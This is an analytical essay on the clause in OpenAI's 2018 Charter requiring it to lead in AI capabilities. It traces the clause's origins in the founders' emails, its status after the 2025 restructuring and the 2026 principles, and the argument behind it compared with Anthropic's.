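# OpenAI's claim that it must lead in AI capabilities to influence AGI

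## What the Charter says about technical leadership

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit research laboratory. The Charter is a short statement of the principles OpenAI would follow in carrying out its mission. In it, OpenAI wrote that to be "effective at addressing AGI's impact on society", it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

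In the Charter, OpenAI claims that an organisation must be among those building the most capable systems to influence how very powerful AI affects the world, and that arguing for good laws and careful engineering would not have enough effect by itself. A dash joins the two claims in the original, so reading the second as the reason for the first is an interpretation. OpenAI offered no evidence for either claim and did not specify how near the front counts as the cutting edge. The heading, "Technical leadership", suggests being ahead of everyone, but a laboratory level with two or three others could meet the wording of the sentence itself. The word "alone" leaves a role for policy and safety work, which OpenAI held must have capability behind it.

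AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines in the Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is based on what systems can do in the economy, not on consciousness or likeness to a human mind. It includes no test for whether a system qualifies, which became awkward once a contract depended on it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes how Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI arrived. According to documents that The Information, a technology news site, described in December 2024, the two companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in all. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent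 expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they agreed terms under which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress, which Willison interprets as the end of the AGI clause.

This vagueness affects the leadership clause less than other parts of the Charter, because anyone can judge roughly who is on the cutting edge by comparing existing models, without defining AGI.

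People in the field now usually call the cutting edge the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few developers able to build them. Reaching it takes compute, the computing power used to train and run models, which developers measure in operations, chips, money or gigawatts of electrical capacity. OpenAI acknowledged the cost as early as July 2019, when it announced an investment from Microsoft and wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that producing ever more powerful AI "requires a lot of capital for computational power". An organisation that accepts the leadership clause therefore also accepts the need to spend heavily on compute, and how much it must spend depends heavily on its competitors.

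### The four headings

The Charter opens with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI says it will try to build AGI directly, but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same result. OpenAI's own success at building AGI is therefore a means to that mission. The rest of the Charter has four headings.

Before its leadership clause, the Charter discusses the influence OpenAI expects to have over AGI. Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use whatever influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says it owes humanity its "primary fiduciary duty", a term from trust law for an obligation to put someone else's interests first. It also expects to need "substantial resources", and promises to minimize conflicts of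 interest among employees and stakeholders.

In the Charter's "Long-term safety" section, OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt it. OpenAI was worried that the late stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of a trigger, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

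After promising to drop out of a race under certain conditions, OpenAI states under the heading "Technical leadership" that it has to be among the front-runners. The two are consistent on paper, because the warning concerns late-stage development. OpenAI could try to stay at the front for years and still stand aside at the end for a project it trusted. But the Charter doesn't cover the years in between, when several laboratories might each decide that they had to be on the cutting edge and act on it. OpenAI made no exception to the leadership clause for the case in which its own efforts to keep up make the others hurry.

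A second sentence under the same heading gets less attention. In it, OpenAI said it expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI" and would "strive to lead" in the areas "directly aligned with our mission and expertise". Leading is a stronger aim than being on the cutting edge, but OpenAI promised only to strive for it, and only in some areas, which it did not list. A generous reader could fit most commercial uses of a capable language model under "mission and expertise", while a strict one would ask how each product bears on AGI going well. On either reading, this sentence is the closest the Charter comes to giving a reason for OpenAI to be prominent in the ordinary uses of AI before AGI arrives.

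The Charter's last section, "Cooperative orientation", commits OpenAI to working with other research and policy institutions and to providing public goods. In 2018 this included publishing most of its research, but the company expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing and to make sharing work on safety, policy and standards more important.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

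OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, described a goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and a wish to "help the world build safe AI technology" as part of a larger community. The Charter added a requirement, absent from those mission statements, that OpenAI be at the forefront of AI capabilities. OpenAI presented the Charter as a strategy refined over two years with comments from people inside and outside the company.

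In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn returns up to a limit, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above it. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced this structure with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which has no profit caps. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), directors of such a corporation may favor public goals even at the expense of sales or profits, without the usual legal duty to put investors' returns first. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and received a 26 per cent stake, worth about $130 billion at the time.

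Observers disagree about how much of the original purpose survived. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, compares OpenAI with Google and Anthropic and concludes that all three end up putting money ahead of mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal form, because the cost of training and running AI keeps them raising funds. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a former OpenAI employee and several outside advocates call the restructuring contrary to the charitable mission but much better than OpenAI's first proposal, mainly because directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions on safety and security.

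Willison found that the Charter's wording had not changed since at least March 2019, so the leadership clause that a nonprofit wrote for itself became a principle of a company with outside shareholders.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), under the name of its chief executive, Sam Altman. It keeps the mission sentence and sets out five principles, where the Charter has four headings. It is more than twice as long as the Charter but uses "AGI" twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter.

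| | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | Broadly distributed benefits; long-term safety; technical leadership; cooperative orientation | Democratization; empowerment; universal prosperity; resilience; adaptability |
| OpenAI's own capability | Must be on the cutting edge | No requirement |
| Another project close to AGI | Stop competing and start assisting, if the project is value-aligned and safety-conscious | No such pledge; periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" |
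| Reason for large resources | To fulfil the mission | To make prosperity universal, through cheap and plentiful AI |
| Concentrated power | Avoid uses of AI that bring it about | Resist it, through wide access and democratic decisions about AI |
| Openness | Publish most research now, less later | Release systems step by step, so that society can adapt to each |
| Changes of principle | The Charter is to guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | Update positions with experience, and be open about when, how and why |

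Two commitments that appeared next to each other in 2018 are missing from the right-hand column. The press noticed the loss of the stop-and-assist clause. Desmarais (2026) reported in the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That goes further than the evidence, because Altman left the pledge out without revoking it or mentioning the Charter. Desmarais also treats the two texts as older and newer versions of one document, but OpenAI published them as separate pages.

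The disappearance of the leadership requirement drew less comment, perhaps because nobody thinks OpenAI has stopped trying to lead. OpenAI's stated reason for wanting capability and the resources behind it has changed. In 2018 it said it needed capability to influence what AGI does to society. In 2026 Altman defends buying "huge amounts of compute" as a way to put AI in everyone's hands. He presents two possible futures, one in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which power is decentralised among people. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he leaves out a third, in which many providers compete, and interprets the principles as also being a rationale for OpenAI's business decisions.

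The 2026 reasoning arguably still implies that OpenAI must lead, since a company cannot distribute AGI it does not have, but the implication is weak. A developer could stay a year behind the best models and still distribute very good ones to billions of people. That would achieve most of what the 2026 reasoning calls for, but would count as failure under the 2018 reasoning.

Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes AGI as "rhetorically defused" in the new text. The word counts support that description for this one document, but they are a poor guide to OpenAI's ambitions. Six weeks later, *Built for broad benefit* (2026), by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed a personal AGI for everyone on Earth and an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals.

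### Whether the clause still stands

OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter when it published the new principles. The full text, including the leadership clause, was still on its website on 24 June 2026, and the company has announced no withdrawal since. OpenAI also had a legal reason to keep the Charter online. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its October 2025 restructuring, and both asked for commitments about the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the corporation would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Neither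 side can end that memorandum without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

The attorneys general appear to have wanted the Charter as a restraint. A lawyer in the Delaware office told the Financial Times that it was "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain, which quotes the remark, welcomed the Charter chiefly for the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to stop racing. But the condition covers the whole document, so the two states also secured the statement that OpenAI must be at the forefront of AI capabilities.

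Not For Private Gain notes that the stop-and-assist commitment would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not. The same is true of the leadership clause. The California memorandum requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the corporation's mission, but the list of changes that need notice does not include changes to the Charter. The memorandum refers to the Charter "as published" at a web address, which could mean the October 2025 text or whatever OpenAI puts there. Taking the page down would plainly break OpenAI's commitment to California, but it is much less clear whether rewriting a sentence would.

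Even if the Charter were fully binding, its clause on technical leadership would be difficult to enforce. An attorney general would be unlikely to sue OpenAI for falling behind. OpenAI's leaders can cite the clause to justify their actions, so its standing depends mostly on whether they still cite it.

In 2026 they have mostly given other reasons. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda of 3 June that "five core principles" guide its work, and linked to Altman's new text. Five days later, Altman and Pachocki called frontier capability "only part of the job" and said the larger part was turning it into tools that people can use. They made one argument close to the old clause, though without mentioning the Charter. They said that progress on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) will need capable AI working alongside human researchers.

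Altman promised in April to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the leadership clause has lapsed, OpenAI owes an explanation it has not given. Otherwise, the company has two sets of principles in force and has not explained how they fit together. Most likely, the clause remains a formal principle that OpenAI has stopped using in public.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argued all the leading laboratories should accept the limits together, because otherwise the cautious ones would be left behind. In 2018, much the same fear had led OpenAI to conclude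 that it had to keep up.

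## The argument step by step

OpenAI's conclusion that it had to keep up depends on a longer argument than the one sentence in the Charter, starting from the idea that building AGI is a means to an end. Greg Brockman said in a 2019 interview that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well for humanity. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which former employees, legal experts and others asked two attorneys general to stop OpenAI's first restructuring plan, quotes Brockman to show that any wish to build AGI must rank below the mission. On that view, OpenAI has reason to be at the frontier only while being there makes a good outcome more likely.

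Getting from that goal to "must be on the cutting edge" takes five premises:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not OpenAI takes part.
2. The organisations that build AGI shape its effects more than anyone else does.
3. Policy and safety work by outsiders cannot substitute for building.
4. OpenAI would use its influence better than whoever would otherwise hold its place.
5. The good that OpenAI does with this influence outweighs any harm it does by making AGI arrive sooner.

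### Which premises OpenAI stated

The Charter states only the claim about outsiders more or less outright, and the word "alone" makes it weaker there than in the list above. OpenAI came close to stating that builders have the most influence by saying it could not be effective without capability. It left the other three premises implicit.

Altman had been more explicit in a private 2015 email, quoted in *Not for Private Gain*. He wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The second point is a weak version of the claim that OpenAI would be a better builder, because it gives a reason to want an alternative to Google but not to trust OpenAI in particular. In the Charter, OpenAI neither compared itself with other developers nor weighed its influence against the harm of speeding up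 AI development.

People in the field still dispute the premise that AGI is inevitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argues that developers should pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks fail. If Lifland is right that a deal is possible, laboratories that compete because they think AGI is inevitable are helping to make it inevitable. The premise also leaves out timing, since OpenAI could be right that someone would eventually build AGI and still have brought the date forward by years.

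Altman himself qualified the idea that builders have the most influence when he wrote in April 2026 that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone." His example was a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. Society would then need defences against pathogens in general, which no AI lab could supply by building its own model carefully. Builders might still have more influence than anyone else, but much would remain outside their control.

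### Necessary and sufficient

If advocacy alone is not enough, something must be added to it, but that need not be a frontier laboratory of one's own. It could be a law, or a right to inspect what other developers are doing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing employee-like access to its models and training processes. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and had begun working with such evaluators by November. These evaluators have more influence than an advocate without building models themselves. OpenAI could fairly answer that the arrangement works only where developers agree to it or governments require it, and that the company could count on neither in 2018.

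The opposite mistake is to treat capability as sufficient for influence. Governments and rivals may ignore the advice of the laboratory with the best model. That laboratory may also depend so heavily on revenue that it cannot afford to use the influence it has. If Lévesque is right that the cost of AI pushes all the leading laboratories to put money ahead of mission, the second problem is more serious, because the spending needed to reach the frontier also limits what a laboratory can do there.

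### Three readings of "on the cutting edge"

The phrase can mean being first, being among the leaders, or being close enough behind to study models similar to the best ones. The choice of meaning greatly affects how hard OpenAI has to race.

| Reading | What OpenAI must do | Racing required |
|---|---|---|
| First | Keep its best model ahead of every rival's | Most. Each rival's advance demands a response, and two laboratories cannot both succeed |
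| Among the leaders | Stay level with a small leading group | A good deal. OpenAI need not set the pace, but it must match the pace that others set |
| Close enough to study | Have models similar enough to the best that research on them carries over | Least. OpenAI can follow at a distance and need not sell what it builds |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A laboratory that paused for half a year could therefore drop out of the leading group, though its models might still be good enough for research. Anthropic's early work with Claude is an example of the least demanding reading of the claim. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, and began offering it to the public only after the gap between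 Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

How advanced OpenAI's models need to be depends on the kind of influence it wants. Safety research needs a model near the frontier. Getting other companies to copy good practices works better from the lead, according to Amodei, but still works to some extent from behind. Preventing everyone else from building AGI would take an enormous lead. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* covers a staff meeting in October 2026 at which Altman set out three possibilities. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese account of that article, they were an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the main laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop its rivals. Altman preferred the regulator and opposed the single company, but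 he also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind. His remarks best fit the middle reading, in which OpenAI keeps up with its rivals without dominating them.

If influence comes in degrees, as Amodei suggests, the word "must" in the leadership clause is too strong. A laboratory that falls from first place to third loses only some of its influence. Whether racing to stay first is worthwhile then depends on how much influence the laboratory would otherwise lose.

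### The break-even condition

Competing at the frontier can raise the chance of a good outcome through influence, and lower it by using up time that people could have spent preparing. By the standard of OpenAI's own mission, competing is worthwhile when

**w × d > t × v**

Here *w* is the chance that the outcome depends on decisions made by the organisation in OpenAI's position, and *d* is how much more likely a good outcome is in those cases if OpenAI makes the decisions rather than its replacement. The variable *t* is the number of months by which OpenAI's participation brings AGI forward, and *v* is how much each lost month reduces the chance of a good outcome.

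Every number in the next table is invented. "Points" are percentage points of probability.

| Invented case | w | d | Gain (w × d) | t | v | Loss (t × v) | Worth competing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 points | 6 months | 0.2 points | 1.2 points | Yes |
| OpenAI has half the advantage | 20% | 5 points | 1.0 points | 6 months | 0.2 points | 1.2 points | No |
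| OpenAI is no better | 20% | 0 points | 0 points | 6 months | 0.2 points | 1.2 points | No |
| Twice the acceleration | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 points | 12 months | 0.2 points | 2.4 points | No |
| Time is worth more | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 points | 6 months | 1 point | 6.0 points | No |
| Hardly any acceleration | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 points | 3 days | 0.2 points | 0.02 points | Yes |

Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles its side of the condition. But the argument can work only if *d*, OpenAI's advantage over its replacement, is positive, and it can easily be zero or negative. If OpenAI is no better than its replacement, no amount of influence makes up for even a day of lost preparation, and if it is worse, more influence does more harm. If OpenAI does have some advantage, whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on how much preparation time is lost because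 OpenAI participates and how valuable that time is.

Extra time is probably more useful now than it was in 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have done much with it. He compares studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

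On those assumptions, it matters which months OpenAI's participation removes. If its early work made every later stage of AI arrive six months sooner without shortening any of them, the world would have lost six months of the early period, when researchers had little to work with. If competition instead shortens the present stage, the world loses the months that Amodei considers most valuable. Some early acceleration would even be beneficial if, as the compute-overhang argument holds, early scaling prevents a more sudden jump later. The case for pursuing the frontier in 2018 is therefore stronger than the case for racing in 2026, even for someone who accepts every other premise.

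The amount of acceleration is harder to estimate. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei, in the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, calls very substantial in so close a race. He is describing how far the delay set Anthropic back against its competitors, not how much later AGI will arrive. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and a few weeks at one laboratory are a small part of that. Neither view establishes the total effect of OpenAI's participation, because a short delay at one of several closely matched companies differs from the arrival of a new competitor that prompts others to spend more. Many small accelerations can also add up, even if each looks harmless when someone decides on it.

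The condition leaves out the value of having AGI's benefits sooner. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, gives that value much weight. Counting it would make competing easier to justify, but would also move the argument away from influence, the only reason OpenAI gave in the leadership clause.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains a similar argument with more of the working shown. OpenAI did not explain in 2018 how capability would turn into influence. Anthropic names one route, which is research. It argues that:

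- the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level;
- some safety methods work only on large models;
- researchers need to see how those methods behave as models grow;
- if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it.

Anthropic also argues that it needs to develop models in-house because interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and experiments with further training both require more access than another company's customers get. This argument supports being close enough to study the best models, but gives much less support to being first or selling a product quickly.

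Anthropic accepts that its research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and calls this a difficult trade-off. It sets out three scenarios, which correspond closely to different values in the break-even condition. In the optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are nearly enough, so a careful developer has little advantage over a careless one and losing time does little harm. In the intermediate scenario, success takes a great deal of work, and a careful developer could make a large difference. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, so being better at building it has almost no benefit, and a frontier laboratory helps only if it finds the evidence, warns others and persuades them to stop.

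The argument for building therefore gets most of its support from the intermediate scenario. In the discussion thread *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one commenter objected that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up progress by racing each other. The commenter wrote that even a chance of about 33 per cent of the pessimistic scenario is a lot to be accelerating towards. This is a good objection to any version of the argument that averages over the scenarios but leaves out the effect of acceleration in the worst one.

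By November 2026 the emphasis had moved from doing research to setting an example. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors adopt them to avoid losing staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He also compares the risk from AI with what it would be "if we didn't exist", a comparison OpenAI left out of its Charter. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but he is judging his own company.

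### When every laboratory thinks it is better

Anthropic's argument has the same structure as OpenAI's, and any other developer could adopt it. Each developer could conclude that AGI is coming, that those who build AGI will shape it, and that it would be a better builder than the others, but they cannot all be right about the last point. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, makes a historical version of this objection in an interview with Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*. She says that the British, Dutch and French empires each justified expansion by claiming to be morally better than the others, and that AI companies now do the same. She holds OpenAI responsible for turning the pursuit of AGI into a race.

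Recent statements fit Hao's description. In a POLITICO interview condensed in Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), Altman described large differences with Anthropic and called it unacceptable for one San Francisco laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits. Amodei believes the world is safer because Anthropic exists. They are partly applying different standards, since Altman stresses the danger of concentrated power and Amodei stresses care in building. Outsiders who weigh concentrated power and careless building differently could reach different values of *d* from the same facts. The leaders' sincerity doesn't help much either, since leaders of a worse laboratory would probably also believe in their laboratory.

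The best reply is that OpenAI only has to be better than whoever would take its place, not better than every other laboratory. Several laboratories can meet that standard at once. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each keep out a more careless company, all three can truthfully say that their presence helps.

This reply saves the premise from contradiction, but it adds the assumption that only a limited number of companies can be at the frontier. When OpenAI entered the field, Google did not leave it. If a new laboratory doesn't displace a competitor, it can't claim to be better than the company that would otherwise have taken its place, and its main effect may be to make everyone hurry. Scarce researchers, chips and capital do limit how many companies can compete, so some displacement is plausible, but OpenAI would need to show that it happened. The reply also supports being among the leaders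 more than it supports being first, since OpenAI could keep a careless company out of the leading group without beating the careful ones.

Altman and Brockman's post of November 2026 suggests a different solution. Constantin quotes them as saying that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. If all of them kept to it, nobody would need to settle which laboratory was the best. But this would require coordination, and the original argument for leading relied heavily on the expectation that others would not hold back.

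### When a decision counts as following the clause

OpenAI has had many reasons to raise money, launch products and buy compute, and most companies do these things without a Charter. Blaming or crediting the leadership clause for a particular decision therefore requires looking at what OpenAI's leaders said about it. Their explanations fall into three groups:

- **Citing the clause.** A leader names the Charter's requirement, or quotes it, as a reason for the decision.
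- **Using its reasoning.** A leader says that OpenAI needs capability, or the money and compute behind it, to influence how AGI turns out, but does not mention the Charter.
- **Giving another reason.** A leader appeals to something else, such as revenue, customer demand, wider prosperity or national competition.

In April 2026, Altman explained OpenAI's compute purchases by appealing to universal prosperity, an argument that belongs in the last group. OpenAI's statement in November that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" belongs there too, since it is a reason to want several strong companies, whether or not OpenAI is one of them.

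Altman probably used the clause's reasoning in a remark to staff in October, but the remark is weaker evidence than a published statement would be. Huxiu reports, secondhand from two people familiar with the meeting, that he said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to coordinate. He was discussing how the world should govern superintelligence, which brings the remark close to the clause's reasoning. However, any chief executive might say that their company must not fall behind.

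This grouping is based on the reasons leaders gave, which may differ from their motives. A leader can cite the Charter for a decision made on commercial grounds, or act on the clause for years without mentioning it. Emails and internal documents written before a decision are better evidence of motive than explanations published afterwards.

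## How the clause was written, 2015 to 2018

Much of the private correspondence among OpenAI's founders before the Charter is now public because one of them, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, later sued Altman and other co-founders. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles emails from the court filings and from posts in which OpenAI defended itself. Both sides released the emails with a lawsuit in mind, and Musk sent or received nearly all of them. The collection includes little of what OpenAI's staff wrote to each other without him, and he left the board about six weeks before the Charter was ready.

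### An alternative to Google

On 25 May 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the field's top 50 or so people, hold the technology for the world through a nonprofit, and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk thought this was probably worth a conversation.

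A month later Altman wrote that the mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. This ambition to be first predates the Charter by almost three years and goes further than its leadership clause. Altman was also planning a public letter on regulation. He proposed to release it once the laboratory was under way, with a remark that, now that they were doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He seems to have thought that advocacy for regulation would come better from someone building AI, but he didn't argue that it would fail otherwise.

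At first the founders planned to counter Google by spreading AI widely. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a Wired fact checker, explaining that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. On that theory, OpenAI had to be good enough to produce things worth sharing, but did not need to stay ahead of the people it shared them with.

The founders had already agreed that the sharing might be temporary. In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published email, warned Musk that open-sourcing AI could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, replied that the concern was a hard takeoff, a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In that case, if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing the science could help someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware build an unsafe one. Sutskever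 concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

If OpenAI was going to stop sharing its science just when the science became powerful, it would need another source of influence by then, and its own systems were the obvious candidate. Nobody in the exchange drew that conclusion, but the Charter contains both an expectation of publishing less and a requirement to be on the cutting edge.

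Musk's main concern in early 2016 was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier. He guessed that its chance of creating what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10 per cent within two to three years. He told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence that DeepMind held such a philosophy. His remedy was to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers.

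In February 2016, Sutskever also put people ahead of computers. He told Musk that researchers could not yet build AI because they lacked key ideas, which top people produce. He said massive computer clusters were worth having but "play a less important role".

### The turn to compute

Sixteen months later, Sutskever had changed his mind about the clusters. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and the experiments kept getting larger. On 12 June 2017 he told Musk that, until recently, a large cluster had let a laboratory run many experiments at once but had not let it run a much bigger one quickly, so Google had only a modest advantage over a university. He said researchers could now combine hundreds of GPUs (the chips used to train neural networks) to run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. He attributed 95 per cent of progress to running big experiments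 quickly, and estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

This gave OpenAI a much stronger need for money. A small laboratory with excellent people could keep up if progress depended mainly on ideas, but if it came from large experiments, a laboratory without the hardware would fall behind however good its people were.

Sutskever developed the point on 12 July, in an email headed "The business of building AGI" that also listed what OpenAI needed. He observed that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. When an experiment takes longer, he argued, researchers struggle to keep it all in their heads, and when it takes less time, they build a bigger model. The available hardware therefore limits what they can discover. He compared AI to particle physics, where cleverness can't make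 up for an accelerator that is too small.

| | Position in July 2017 | What Sutskever wanted or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Results | A win at one-on-one Dota against a test player from the North American top 30 | The best AI results each year |
| GPUs | 600 | 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year |
| Staff | 55 | 80 in January 2018, 120 in January 2019, 200 in January 2020 |
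| Hardware compared with rivals | About 100,000 GPUs at Google Brain and 15,000–20,000 at Facebook's laboratory, by OpenAI's estimate | An "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras |
| Hardware needed for AGI | | Less than $10 billion |

He wanted the new chips because even 5,000 GPUs would have been a twentieth of what he thought Google Brain had. Having the best results every year and an overwhelming hardware advantage amounts to being first, which is the most demanding meaning of "on the cutting edge". OpenAI chose milder words for the Charter nine months later.

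The July email also comes closer than any other in the archive to explaining how capability would lead to influence. Sutskever wrote that, with enough funding, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He did not explain which conditions he meant, or why the organisation that set them would keep any influence afterwards.

His urgency came partly from short timelines. He expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years. He thought that in as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might produce AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years, by his estimate, so AGI could arrive as early as 2023. His bet on very large experiments has held up much better than his timelines. For example, he expected researchers to have solved robotics completely by 2020,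 which they had not.

Dario Amodei, who had joined OpenAI from Google in 2016, also made this argument. In 2017 he wrote a 26-page internal paper, "Big Blob of Compute", arguing that machine intelligence is essentially a matter of scale. Long Yue (龙玥, 2026) describes the paper in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of Kevin Roose's investigation for The Atlantic.

OpenAI later recalled larger estimates from this period than the emails show. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) writes that it realised in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of compute, and that everyone understood the mission would take billions of dollars per year. That July, Sutskever requested less than $18 million for the following year. In August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, suggested that an initial raise of $200 million to $1 billion would satisfy Brockman and Sutskever.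 The phrase "billions per year" appears in the archive only in an email Musk sent in December 2018. Sutskever expected spending to grow exponentially, so he may have foreseen billions a year eventually, but the published emails don't show the founders using that figure in early 2017.

The founders did not think donations would easily cover even the smaller sums. OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, uses messages from that summer to show that Musk agreed a company was needed. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and suggested it was another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a three-stage path in which OpenAI would stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit working on research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at some unspecified date.

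### Who should hold the lead

The founders then fell out over who would control the company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create such a dictatorship. For the same reason, they would not build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

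They had doubts about Altman too. They asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk ended the negotiation within minutes, and OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being.

The case for leading assumes that OpenAI would use its power better than whoever would otherwise have it, but two of the founders doubted whether the other two would. Sutskever admitted that they had not seriously considered the implications of success because it had seemed hubristic to do so. The Charter included a promise about concentrated power but did not specify who should control OpenAI.

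That autumn OpenAI's leaders also heard a proposal for another way to gain influence. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal reported in a 2026 article, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired presented a plan for OpenAI to coordinate the AI companies with each other, and ultimately with the US government, to get something like an international regime for advanced AI. A coordinator needs the companies' trust more than it needs the best model, although companies may not listen to a coordinator that has nothing they want.

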